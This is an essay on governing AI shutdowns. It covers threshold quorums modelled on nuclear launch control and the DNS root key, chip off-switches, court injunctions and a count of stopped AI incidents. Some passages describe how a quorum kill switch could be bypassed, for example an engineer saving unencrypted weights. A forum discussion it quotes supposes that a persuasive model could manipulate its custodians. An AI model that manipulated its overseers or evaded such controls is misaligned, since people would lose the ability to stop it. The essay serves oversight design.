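The Air Force aims to launch whenever the president orders it and at no other time. Its Personnel Reliability Program therefore screens out officers who might fire without an order and officers who might not turn their keys when ordered. The second officer is there to prevent an unauthorized launch and has no say in whether to go to war, so two-person control offers no protection against a terrible order from the president.

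A developer could adopt the same rule by requiring two engineers to enter any command that shuts down a model. This would guard against a rogue employee or an intruder with one stolen password, but it would not settle who may decide on the shutdown. The nuclear example also shows that a quorum can act quickly. The Park Service estimates that a crew would have finished its work in less than five minutes, because they were already on duty, trained and sitting at the controls.

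### The internet's root key

The internet's naming system translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Digital signatures let a computer check that the answer it receives is genuine, and those signatures ultimately depend on one key, the root key-signing key. PTI, an affiliate of the nonprofit ICANN, operates the key and keeps it in hardware security modules at two guarded sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California.

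Volunteers from the technical community help guard the root zone's signing key. In a talk to Czech and Slovak network engineers, Ondřej Filip counted seven "crypto officers" for each site and another seven people who hold recovery shares. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of a site's seven officers to activate the device that contains the key. The officers must come from separate organizations with no ties to PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the list of top-level domains.

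The officers normally meet for a "key ceremony" four times a year, at alternating sites:

1. Each officer uses a physical key to open a deposit box that contains a smart card.
2. The officers insert their cards one at a time until three have activated the device. The PIN for every card is 11223344, and IANA publishes it, so the protection comes from guarding the cards.
3. The device signs the working keys that Verisign will use for the next three months. Three officers must stay for as long as the device is active.

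The public can watch the key ceremonies. On *Root KSK Ceremony 59*, its page for the November 2025 ceremony in Culpeper, IANA invites observers to read the draft script beforehand and promises a live broadcast and a recording. IANA also publishes the logs, and independent auditors report on the controls, according to *DNSSEC Information*.

This system uses secret sharing only for recovery. The officers' cards only activate a device that already contains the whole root key. If the devices at both sites failed, five of the seven recovery share holders would have to bring their cards to rebuild the key that encrypts the backups. The higher threshold is sensible, because anyone with that key and a backup could load the root key into their own device. Each share holder must prove once a year that they still have their share.

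### The 2026 key change

In October 2026, the internet switched to a new root key for only the second time. The officers operated the equipment for the change but did not decide when it would happen. The dates come from IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* and *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, and from *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS.

- **April 26, 2024:** A ceremony produced the new key. The second site received its copy in July.
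- **January 11, 2025:** The operator published the new key so that networks around the world could begin to trust it.
- **October 11, 2026:** The new key began signing. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned but that it was assessing reports of effects on some systems.
- **January 11, 2027:** The operator plans to revoke the old key, and to delete it at a ceremony in April.

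ICANN scheduled the first change for 2017 but postponed it to October 2018 after learning from data that many network operators had not updated their systems. The people with the smart cards did not make that decision, which required judging the harm to users, much as a holder would before revoking an AI model.

The officers could in theory exert pressure by staying away, because the root key is in effect a system of renewable authorization. The root's signatures expire, and if nobody renewed them, computers that check signatures would start rejecting genuine answers. But five of a site's seven officers would have to refuse, and the operator could then use the other site.

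IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) also allows the operator to bypass its own quorum. If the officers cannot come in time, staff may drill open the deposit boxes. If neither site is accessible, they may create a temporary key elsewhere. In both cases they must film and attest to their actions. This is reasonable for a service that must never stop, but it means the quorum makes a bypass conspicuous but doesn't prevent it.

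Root key ceremonies are too slow to be a model for emergencies. The policy requires the operator to be able to hold one at 30 days' notice, and *Trusted Community Representative Roles* gives 48 to 72 hours as the expected notice even for an emergency ceremony. In June 2026, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take its models offline. Ceremonies would be better suited to rare, planned acts, such as deleting a model's weights or replacing a revocation system's keys.

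### Why a stop should need fewer votes

Two-person rules usually make a dangerous action harder. A missile launch can't be undone, so the Air Force accepts some risk that an authorized launch will fail in order to prevent an unauthorized one. Stopping an AI model is usually the safe action, because the developer can turn it back on. Each additional vote required to stop a model leaves a possibly dangerous system running while the key holders look for another supporter. This argues for requiring few holders to agree to a stop (a low *k*) and more to agree to loosen a restriction.

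*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) applies this idea to a proposed system for isolating dangerous models. To favor safety, three votes from a group of seven administrators would be enough to tighten a model's isolation, but loosening it would take five.

The arithmetic is reversed when a system needs signatures to keep running. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to license AI chips, mainly so that a thief could not issue licenses with one stolen key. If *k* of *n* parties must sign each license, then *n* − *k* + 1 refusals stop the chips. If three of five parties must sign, it takes three refusals, and if all five must sign, one is enough.

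Requiring more signatures for renewal therefore reduces the number of refusals needed to stop the chips. But a lost key has the same effect as a refusal. If four of five keyholders must sign, the loss of two keys would eventually shut down every chip. The paper recommends encrypted backups in several places, and licenses that last long enough, perhaps days, to allow time to restore a broken connection.

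Replacing a stolen key would also be harder than replacing the internet's root key. Network operators can adopt a new root key through a software update, yet the 2026 change still took two and a half years from the key's creation to its first use. The off-switch design builds the verification key permanently into each chip so that the owner cannot alter it, but this also means that nobody can replace it. The design partly addresses this by using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would affect fewer of them.

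### An example with five holders

A simple calculation shows the tradeoff in choosing *k*. Suppose five holders vote independently, and each votes for a stop with probability 0.9 when it is warranted and 0.05 when it is not. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured how such holders would vote.

The chance of a stop is the chance that at least *k* of the five vote for it. For a warranted stop with *k* = 3, it is the sum of the chances that exactly three, four or five do:

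10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.073 + 0.328 + 0.590 = 0.991

| Votes needed | Warranted stop succeeds | Unwarranted stop succeeds | Unwarranted stop, with a 2% chance of shared pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 22.6% | 24.2% |
| 2 | 99.95% | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 0.12% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 0.003% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 59.0% | Almost never | 2.0% |

Requiring every holder to agree misses four in ten warranted stops, even though each holder is right nine times in ten. If any one holder can act alone, more than a fifth of unwarranted stops go through.

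The best choice between these extremes depends on how often alarms are genuine and how much worse a missed stop is than a needless one. Suppose the holders consider 1,000 alarms, of which ten are genuine. Requiring three votes instead of two would prevent about 21 needless stops and add about 0.08 missed ones. The third vote is worth requiring unless a missed stop is more than about 260 times as harmful as a needless one. Failing to stop a catastrophe might well be that harmful, which would favor two votes. Letting one holder act alone would make sense only if a missed stop were more than about 45,000 times as harmful.

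That calculation assumes that all five holders are available. If each can respond in time only 80 percent of the time, a warranted stop goes through 86 percent of the time under a three-vote rule and almost 98 percent under a two-vote rule. Two votes are now the better choice if a missed stop is at least about 12 times as harmful as a needless one. The case for a low *k* is therefore strongest when the holders are hard to reach.

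The last column of the table drops the assumption of independence by adding a 2 percent chance that one pressure, such as a threat from a government they all fear, moves all five holders at once to support an unwarranted stop. With three votes, the error rises from 0.12 percent to about 2.1 percent, because 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0012 = 0.021. Requiring a fourth or fifth vote barely reduces it. Likewise, if there is a 2 percent chance that something moves all the holders to refuse a warranted stop, even a one-vote rule fails at least 2 percent of the time. Beyond a modest *k*, finding independent holders is therefore more useful than requiring more votes.

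### When a stop is dangerous

Stopping a system is sometimes unsafe. Perez contrasts an escalator, which anyone can stop at any moment, with a process plant, which operators must shut down in sequence, and a railway, where a stop affects the whole network. If a shutdown cuts a chemical plant's cooling before the reaction has ended, it can cause the accident it was meant to prevent.

The same danger arises when an AI agent is partway through a task that other people depend on, such as balancing an electricity grid or moving a hospital's records to a new system. Blycha and colleagues cite the legal scholar Kolt's observation that shutting down an agent in a high-stakes setting may be impractical or cause large losses. Someone may also have to deal separately with each subordinate agent the first one started.

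Raising *k* for such systems would make a dangerous stop rarer but no safer. A better first step is for the developer and the customer to prepare a safe sequence in which the agent stops accepting new work, hands its tasks to people or a simpler program, and then halts. A low threshold is reasonable for starting that sequence. A cutoff that skips the handover should need more votes, unless the agent is already doing more damage than the cutoff would.

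Actions that can't be undone also justify a higher threshold. The physical measures in the *Guillotine* design range from disconnecting a data center's network cables to flooding the building. Staff can plug a cable back in, so a few votes should be enough to disconnect it. Flooding destroys equipment and perhaps the only evidence of what went wrong.

### Who would hold the shares

The root key's operator chose individual volunteers, whose main task is to make sure the staff follow the published script. Revocation needs holders who can judge evidence at any hour, so organizations with staff on duty would be more suitable. The US government considered a similar arrangement for the root key. A 2008 option, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, would have divided the key among several organizations.

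For a frontier model, the obvious candidates are the developer, a technical agency such as CAISI, an allied country's testing body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, an independent evaluator, and a representative of users who depend on the model. Each could contribute something the others lack. The developer understands the system, the agency may have secret intelligence, and users know what they would lose in a shutdown.

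The key holders' independence matters more than their titles. In a three-of-five scheme, no government or company should be able to direct more than two holders, because a third would effectively give it control of the vote. An evaluator that earns most of its income from the developer should count as a holder the developer can direct. A cloud company that has invested in the developer, as Amazon has in Anthropic, might count as one too. The Clipper chip's two escrow agents failed this test because both belonged to the executive branch.

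If the developer's consent were required, it could block any stop that threatened its revenue. With an ordinary share, it can support a stop but not prevent one. Shamir's weighted scheme would allow it two shares in recognition of its expertise, but the developer would then need only one ally to reach three votes.

Holders must also be able to respond. The yearly check on the root key's recovery shares is worth copying, and regular practice votes would show whether holders answer in time and understand the material they receive. Anyone who repeatedly fails to respond should lose their share because, as calculated above, poor availability quickly weakens a three-vote rule.

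### What the holders need to see

An officer at a root key ceremony can check every step against a published script. A key holder deciding whether to revoke a model has to answer harder questions, such as whether a jailbreak gives attackers a new ability or one they could get from other models. To answer that, the key holder may need the exact prompts, records of who has used them, and a chance to test the same method on weaker models.

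If all five holders rely on the developer's summary, their votes are not really independent, because one misleading report could persuade all of them. The same is true if they rely on an agency that will not reveal its intelligence. Anthropic says officials gave it only a verbal account of the problem in June 2026. A quorum that received the same account would have had little basis to disagree with the government or the company.

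Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence that a stop must be based on. In a quorum, this would mean giving each key holder direct access to the model and the relevant logs. Each holder would also need at least one employee with a security clearance. Some of this evidence would reveal users' private conversations, so holders should see only what bears on the decision.

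The holders would often have to vote before they had finished examining the evidence. This is another reason to require fewer votes for a short suspension than for a long one. They need less certainty for a short suspension if they can use the time to repeat the tests.

### A quorum the developer cannot bypass

A quorum restrains only parties who cannot act without it. The developer of a hosted model runs the servers, so it can switch the model off without the other key holders' agreement. Preventing this would mean taking the servers away from the developer, which would also delay it in a real emergency. Requiring several parties to agree to a revocation therefore protects users well against a wrongful shutdown by the government, but hardly at all against one by the developer. Customers need a law or a contract to protect them against a wrongful shutdown by the developer.

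The developer might also keep a model running after the quorum has voted to stop it. One safeguard is to encrypt the weights and keep the key in a hardware security module that responds only to the quorum. But the servers must decrypt the weights to run the model, and an engineer could then save an unencrypted copy. A binding scheme would need chips that decrypt the weights only internally and require regular permission to continue, as well as inspectors to look for other copies. Mickens and colleagues accept that technology is not enough, and their design includes a legal requirement that potentially dangerous models run on their system.

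*An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, a proposal on an online forum, tries to prevent a bypass by having the developer train and run the model entirely in encrypted form. It relies on fully homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to work on data without decrypting it, and on a technique that hides a program's workings while it runs. Every question to the model and every answer from it would pass through a program that needs *m* of *n* key shares. Custodians would monitor the exchanges and, if the model behaved badly, destroy enough shares to leave fewer than *m*. The model could then no longer understand the outside world or affect it in any intelligible way.

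The design's one real advantage is that a thief who copied the weights could not use them without the shares. The design's author also lists serious weaknesses. The encryption would take so much computing power that ordinary models would outcompete the protected one, and every exchange would have to wait for a quorum. Someone would still have to choose the custodians and define bad behavior.

One forum reader objected that a physical switch in the server room, with keys for several people, would achieve nearly the same thing, and that the switch was never the weak part. Another pointed out that a persuasive model could still manipulate the custodians, because they have to read its decrypted answers to judge them. The author agreed that people are the weakest part but defended the scheme as a marginal improvement on a physical switch.

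Destroying the shares is also unnecessary. The custodians could stop the model by withholding them, and could then restart it if the alarm proved false. Destroying them without a backup would amount to deleting the model. The choice of threshold also involves a tradeoff between making the model easy to stop and protecting it from accidental loss. If any three of five shares are enough to run the model, three custodians must act to stop it. If four are needed, two custodians can stop it, but accidentally losing two shares would disable it permanently.

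A more practical version would keep the divided key but let the model run unencrypted inside protected chips, with the custodians renewing their permission every few hours. This would protect less against an attacker who can break into the chips, but it would avoid most of the extra computation, and the custodians would not have to approve every exchange.

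## A court gives the order

A court offers a combination of protections that no other candidate for the power does. A judge who orders a company to switch off a model must apply a published legal standard, hear the company's side, give written reasons and accept that a higher court may reverse the decision. US federal judges also hold their posts for life, so neither a developer nor a president can remove one over an unwelcome ruling. Key holders in a threshold scheme, by contrast, can vote without explaining themselves.

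If a court order had been required in June 2026, the Commerce Department would have had to tell a judge, before Anthropic's models went offline, which law it relied on and what the jailbreak had unlocked. Anthropic could have replied with its tests of weaker models. The judge might still have ordered a stop, but would have had good reason to treat the public Fable 5 differently from the restricted Mythos 5.

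A customer whose contract promises continued service can also ask a judge to stop the developer from withdrawing a model.

### The test for an injunction

An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. Because a trial can take years, US courts may grant a preliminary injunction that lasts until the case is decided. The Supreme Court set out the current test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008), as described on Justia. Environmental groups had sued the Navy for training with sonar off southern California without first preparing an environmental impact statement. A lower court ordered the Navy to shut down its sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards, and to reduce the sonar's power in certain sea conditions. The Supreme Court threw out both restrictions.

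Anyone who wants a preliminary injunction must satisfy four requirements. Suppose a federal agency asks a court to stop a hosted model because the agency's tests suggest that the model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen.

| What the agency must show | Its argument | The developer's reply |
|---|---|---|
| It will probably win at trial | Offering the model breaks a law, such as the ban on unfair business practices | Congress has never prohibited offering a dangerous model |
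| Irreparable harm is likely without the order | Money cannot make up for deaths in an epidemic | Nobody is known to have used the model this way, and few amateurs have a laboratory |
| The balance of hardships favors it | The developer loses some revenue and can restart the model later | Hospitals and other customers lose a tool they rely on |
| The order serves the public interest | It protects public health | Researchers use the same ability to develop vaccines, and a filter would be enough |

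The agency's biggest difficulty is that a judge cannot stop a model merely because it is dangerous. The agency must show that the developer broke a law, and even a proven violation may not justify a stop. The environmental groups claimed that the Navy owed the public a study, not that sonar was illegal, so the Supreme Court saw no basis for halting the training while the Navy prepared one. By the same reasoning, a court could make a developer publish an overdue safety report but would have little basis for switching off its model in the meantime.

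The requirement of likely harm is also awkward for catastrophic risks. The lower courts had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm, and the Supreme Court called that too lenient. Suppose one model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a million deaths and another has a 90 percent chance of causing 100. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths from the first and 90 from the second, but only the second clearly poses a likely harm. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, in dissent, preferred a sliding scale on which a very strong legal claim could make up for less certain harm. That would help only if the agency had such a claim. Congress could solve the problem more directly by requiring judges to weigh a harm's severity as well as its likelihood.

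*Winter* also shows how much judges defer to security officials. The Court accepted senior officers' predictions that the restrictions would weaken training, although the appeals court had dismissed those predictions as speculative. Similar deference would help a government trying to stop a model on national-security grounds, and it would equally help the Pentagon defend a model the military used against someone else's request to stop it.

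### Orders within hours

A preliminary injunction normally takes weeks, because both sides submit evidence and argue. In an emergency, a judge can grant a temporary restraining order, which keeps things as they are until that hearing. Federal rules allow the judge to grant one *ex parte*, meaning without hearing the other side, if sworn facts show that irreparable injury would occur before the other side could respond. The lawyer requesting the order must explain in writing what they did to notify the other side, or why they should not have to. An order granted this way lasts at most 14 days, but the judge can extend it once for the same period, or for longer if the other side agrees. The other side can ask on two days' notice to have it lifted.

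Judges have used such orders to stop software that was already running. Waledac was a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that its operators controlled remotely and used to send spam. Microsoft did not know who the operators were, so it sued 27 "John Does". In February 2010, it persuaded a federal court in Virginia to order the company that runs the .com registry to disable 277 web addresses, which cut the operators off from the hijacked computers.

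In April 2011, the Justice Department obtained an order from a federal court in Connecticut against Coreflood, a botnet that stole passwords. The order allowed the government to replace the criminals' server with its own and to send infected computers in the United States a command to stop the Coreflood program. The program stayed installed and started again whenever someone restarted the computer, so the government's server had to keep sending the command.

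A court can therefore stop software without knowing who operates it, as long as it can reach a company or server the software depends on. This power would be useful against an AI agent of unknown origin, such as the ones that attacked Hugging Face. But Perez cautions that a fast ruling does not shorten the time investigators need to detect a threat and find a place to intervene. The botnets were also easy cases because no honest customer depended on them.

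A one-sided hearing works only if the side that appears tells the truth. In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked a federal judge in Utah for an *ex parte* order against DEBT Box, a cryptocurrency business. According to Orrick (2024), the SEC's lawyers told the judge that the defendants were moving assets overseas, beyond the reach of US regulators. The judge froze the company's assets and put a receiver in charge of it. Ballard Spahr's *Overreach and Misrepresentation* (2024) recounts that the SEC had made several material misrepresentations, and that the judge would not have granted such drastic relief without them. The court later found that the SEC had acted in bad faith and made it pay part of the defendants' legal fees.

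A government in a hurry could mislead a judge about a jailbreak just as easily. The DEBT Box judge found out about the false claims because the SEC had put them in writing and the defendants could later test them. A spoken account, like the one Anthropic says it received in June, would give defendants much less to test.

### Ordering a company to delete a model

Some orders require a company to delete a model, not just suspend it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, found that the photo app company Everalbum had trained a face-recognition model on users' pictures without proper consent. Deleting only the pictures would have left the company with the model, so the FTC's 2021 order gave Everalbum ninety days to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the biometric data, a remedy that lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement.

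In 2024, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a similar order from a federal court in Pennsylvania. The order gave Rite Aid 45 days to delete the images it had collected for face recognition and every model derived from them, and barred it from using face recognition in its stores or online shops for five years.

Perez considers this approach promising for AI because the danger lies in the weights and in models derived from them. But deletion is hard to verify, because someone can copy weights quickly and further training can make a derived model hard to recognize. Both orders rely on the company's statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it has deleted everything. An agency that supervises a company for years may learn how to check such a statement, but a judge who issues a single order usually lacks both the access and the expertise.

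A ban on use is easier to check from outside, because anyone can see whether a hosted model still answers customers, though not whether the developer still runs it internally. Companies also resist losing a model far more than losing the data behind it. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors required it to delete data but not its models. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*, one lawyer described this as a win because "it isn't required to break the models".

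### Hornbeck and the second moratorium

Courts also cancel stops that agencies have ordered. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, the US Department of the Interior suspended deepwater drilling for six months. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which served deepwater rigs, sued Interior Secretary Ken Salazar. In June, a federal judge in Louisiana blocked what he called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters". The department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed, and the judge wanted evidence about the others.

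The department withdrew the moratorium and issued a second one with the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt and awarded Hornbeck more than $500,000 in legal fees. An appeals court reversed the contempt finding in 2013 because the injunction had prohibited only the first moratorium. Hornbeck had won its case, but drilling stayed suspended until the department lifted the second moratorium in October 2010.

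As in this case, an agency that suspended every frontier model because one had failed would need evidence about each one. That requirement protects careful developers, but it is hard to meet in the first days after an accident, when nobody yet knows whether other models share the fault. An injunction against the agency must also cover any new order with the same effect, or the agency can simply issue another. Companies exploit narrow wording too. After a court ordered Apple to let app developers link to outside payment pages, Apple charged a commission on purchases made through the links. The Supreme Court has agreed to decide whether a party can be held in contempt for violating an injunction's "spirit" when the text does not mention the conduct.

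The drilling suspension also did lasting economic harm. Perez cites research estimating a loss of roughly 60,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast and a 71 percent fall in deepwater permits, though the spill itself must have caused some of that. Two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

More recently, a court took much longer to act. In January 2025, President Trump halted all federal approvals for offshore wind leasing. In a suit brought by states, a federal court in Massachusetts canceled the halt eleven months later, in December, as "arbitrary and capricious and contrary to law", and the administration dropped its appeal in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Drops Its Appeal in Wind-Lease Pause Suit* (2026).

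### A customer stops its supplier

A 2024 dispute over website certificates is the closest precedent for a customer who wants to keep a capability that its supplier must withdraw. A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real site. DigiCert, a certificate issuer, found that it had improperly checked some customers' control of their web addresses because its system had left an underscore off a random code. Industry rules required it to revoke the affected certificates within 24 hours.

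DigiCert's incident report (Rowley, 2024) puts the number of certificates at 83,267. DigiCert notified customers late on July 29. One of them, Alegeus Technologies, which runs benefits websites for US employers, sued for breach of contract in federal court in Utah. heise online's *DigiCert* reports that Alegeus won a restraining order postponing the revocation of its certificates by up to seven days. The judge granted the order on July 30, about seven hours after DigiCert learned of the request and almost four hours before the revocation deadline.

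The CA/Browser Forum, the body of certificate issuers and browser makers that writes the rules, later reviewed the arguments. Its presentation, CA/B Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), goes through the four requirements:

- On the merits, Alegeus argued that DigiCert had promised valid certificates and broken that promise. But the rules oblige every customer to accept that its certificates may be revoked immediately, and the court did not have all the contract documents.
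- On irreparable harm, Alegeus said that people would lose access to their healthcare accounts and that it would face penalties, lawsuits and damage to its reputation.
- On the balance of hardships, it argued that a delay would cost DigiCert nothing and that the whole problem was DigiCert's mistake.
- On the public interest, it argued that millions of consumers would suffer and that seven days made little difference. Nobody had told the judge how the public benefits from strict security rules.

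Within an hour of the order, DigiCert postponed all the revocations, not only those of Alegeus. It said the reason was the danger to critical infrastructure, which it had been discussing with browser makers and customers. DigiCert tried to identify the customers with exceptional reasons for delay, but its staff received more claims than they could handle, so it gave almost everyone until August 3. It revoked all the website certificates by that day, taking five days instead of one. DigiCert and Alegeus resolved their dispute, and the case ended before any court decided who was right.

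The delay was probably reasonable, since a missing underscore posed a small danger and a sudden revocation could have cut patients off from their accounts. But the precedent alarmed the industry. The presentation quotes a warning that customers might use restraining orders "en masse" to get around security controls, and suggests requiring certificate companies to contest such orders.

A similar order could keep a dangerous AI capability running. Warning hospitals before revoking a model gives them time to prepare, but also time to sue. One participant in the DigiCert discussion concluded that the company should have revoked the certificates first and told customers afterward. With AI, that would keep hospitals from blocking the revocation in advance, but it would put patients at risk. A better solution is for the contract to list the emergencies in which the developer may revoke access, and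 for the developer to be ready to show a judge its evidence and the contract at short notice.

### Legion's suit over the June order

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose that makes drafting software for lawyers, sued the US government on June 23, 2026, eleven days after the Commerce Department's order. The company had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its programmers were Canadians working in Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction in the meantime. Anthropic did not join the suit.

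Legion argued that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest", as quoted by Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. It made this argument about two laws in particular:

- **The Export Control Reform Act**, which Commerce had cited. Legion denied that letting someone use a model over the internet is an export. Harvard Law Review finds support for this in a 2016 Commerce rule, under which potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, and in the department's treatment of cloud computing as a service outside export controls.
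- **The International Emergency Economic Powers Act**, which lets the president restrict foreign transactions in an emergency. Its Berman Amendment exempts "informational materials", and Legion argued that the exemption protects the models and their answers.

The export argument is the stronger of the two because the Berman Amendment matters only if the government relies on the emergency law, which Commerce had not cited.

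Legion also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of vast economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had relied on it in February to strike down the president's emergency tariffs, as Rasser notes. Legion could say that an export rule had taken a product from a huge number of users without a vote in Congress. The government could answer that it had restricted only two models from one company, on a matter of national security, where judges usually defer to it.

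No judge ruled on any of this, because Commerce lifted its controls a week after Legion sued and Legion dropped the case. Legion's law firm announced this on July 31 in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), where one of Legion's lawyers said the real question was whether an agency can shut off AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". That question remains open, and a government that ends each stop within a few weeks may never have to defend one in court unless a statute requires it to go to a judge.

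### Three ways to involve a judge

Existing US laws offer three patterns for such a statute. They differ in whether the government must see a judge before it acts.

| Law | Who can act first | When a judge becomes involved | What it would have meant in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace safety law | A judge, at the Labor Department's request | Before the stop | Commerce would have needed a court order on June 12 |
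| Clean Air Act, section 303 | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), if a lawsuit is impracticable | Within 60 days, if the EPA wants to keep its order in force | The shutdown could have begun and ended without a judge |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) | The attorney general, in an emergency | Within seven days | A judge would have received the case by June 19, eleven days before the controls ended |

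A workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant. The inspector can only warn the employer and the workers, and recommend that the Labor Department seek a court order. The department must show that conditions could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious harm before normal enforcement could remove the danger, but it need not show that anyone has broken a specific rule. The court's order must allow the workers needed for a safe shutdown to stay. If the department unreasonably refuses to seek an order, an employee at risk can ask a court to compel it to. This is one of the few remedies in US law for failure to revoke, and a statute on AI could give a similar right to people whom a model endangers.

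The Clean Air Act lets the EPA act against pollution that presents "an imminent and substantial endangerment". Because endangerment means risk, this standard suits an unlikely catastrophe better than the *Winter* test does. But sixty days is too long for AI, since the June shutdown threatened to ruin a business even though it lasted less than a third of that time.

FISA has the tightest deadline. The attorney general may authorize emergency surveillance but must inform a judge at once and apply for a court order within seven days. If the judge refuses or the government does not apply in time, the surveillance must end, and the government generally cannot use what it learned as evidence. No similar remedy would undo the harm of wrongly shutting down a model for a week, though a statute could provide for compensation. The special court that hears surveillance applications has approved the great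 majority of them, but the targets do not know about the cases and cannot oppose them. Court review could be a stronger check on shutdowns, because a developer would know that the government had stopped its model and could contest the decision.

The FISA pattern is the best of the three for emergencies, because officials can act within minutes and the stop ends unless they justify it to a judge. The workplace pattern is better when testers discover a danger weeks before anyone could exploit it, since the government has time to ask a judge first. Rasser proposes something close to the FISA pattern for an AI agency, which could issue a temporary order after a 72-hour emergency review. The order would lapse unless the agency produced an independently validated written finding within 30 days. Courts would review the result.

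### Objections and replies

Perez considers courts and agencies least able to deal with a catastrophe that unfolds faster than they can act. The Alegeus order shows that a judge can rule within hours, but an attack on a power grid might be over by then. Final decisions take far longer. Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's designation in March 2026. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) records that in October the company asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case, which was still open in November. Delay is therefore a decisive objection to requiring a court order before every stop, but a weak objection to setting a deadline for review afterward, because the model is already off while the judge considers the case.

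Courts also act only when someone sues. The future victims of an engineered pathogen do not know they will be victims, and a customer who benefits from a model has no reason to complain about its dangers. Congress can name an agency as the claimant, as it did in the workplace law. When there are too many victims for separate lawsuits, Congress has sometimes bypassed the courts. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, for example, requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, with no court order needed.

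Few judges could assess by themselves whether a jailbreak gives attackers a new ability, but courts can appoint neutral experts. In the Microsoft antitrust case, the court approved a committee of software specialists to monitor compliance. An expert who already knew the model would be most useful in an emergency. Without one, a judge is likely to defer to whichever officials sound most certain, as the Navy's case suggests, and the review adds little.

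Some of the evidence may be secret. Judges can read classified material privately, as the surveillance court routinely does, but the developer cannot answer evidence it has not seen. One remedy is to let a lawyer with a security clearance argue the developer's side. The surveillance court has been able to appoint outside lawyers for a similar role since 2015. The developer would still need a summary detailed enough to test the claim on its own model.

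National borders limit a court's power over foreign companies, and judges disagree about how far their orders should reach. Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order that made Google remove search results worldwide, while the European Union's highest court declined to require worldwide removal in a privacy case. A US court's order to an American developer can reach too far, because switching off the servers affects users everywhere. In June, the UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was still evaluating them. A judge could reduce that harm by exempting such users, but only if someone told the court about them before it ruled.

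## Who has stopped harmful AI systems so far, and how fast

Developers claim to be the fastest at revoking a capability, and critics of courts complain that judges are the slowest. Perez analyzed the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalog of reported harms and near harms, to find out who has stopped harmful AI systems.

### Perez's count of stops

In May 2026 the database contained 1,480 incidents, going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop a set of coding rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, apply the rules to the other 1,400. Without access to the other's answers, each model recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether anyone could have stopped it. Perez settled their disagreements by a procedure fixed in advance and dropped 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to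 the harm, leaving 1,213.

In 972 of these, or 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 divide as follows.

| Who or what stopped the system | Stops | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision | 76 | Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after it began producing racist messages |
| An agency or executive order | 58 | California suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars in 2021 |
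| A court order | 41 | A Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022 |
| An infrastructure provider | 34 | A platform or cloud company cuts off a system that depends on it |
| A built-in technical cutoff | 32 | A safeguard inside the system halts it in real time |

Built-in cutoffs are the closest thing to a literal kill switch, and they were the rarest kind of stop.

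The 80 percent figure depends partly on what counts as a stop. Perez excludes withdrawals that came after the harm was complete. He recorded no stop for a security robot that ran into a small child at a Silicon Valley mall in 2016 and then resumed its patrol, although the mall docked its robots within days. But he did count Uber's decision to suspend its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. The two cases are hard to tell apart, and more cases would have counted as stops under a broader rule.

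### Missing authority and missing technology

Perez also asked what had gone wrong in the 972 incidents without a stop, and classified none of them as impossible to stop. In 340, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something needed for it was missing.

In 506 of those 632 incidents, the technology to stop the system existed, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use it or require its use. One example is COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Researchers and litigants documented its errors and racial skew, but no institution was responsible for suspending it, and it stayed in use for years. In the other 126 incidents, the technology did not exist. A Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer in 2016 because its cameras could not distinguish the trailer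 from a bright sky, and no legal power could have made the car brake for a trailer it had not detected.

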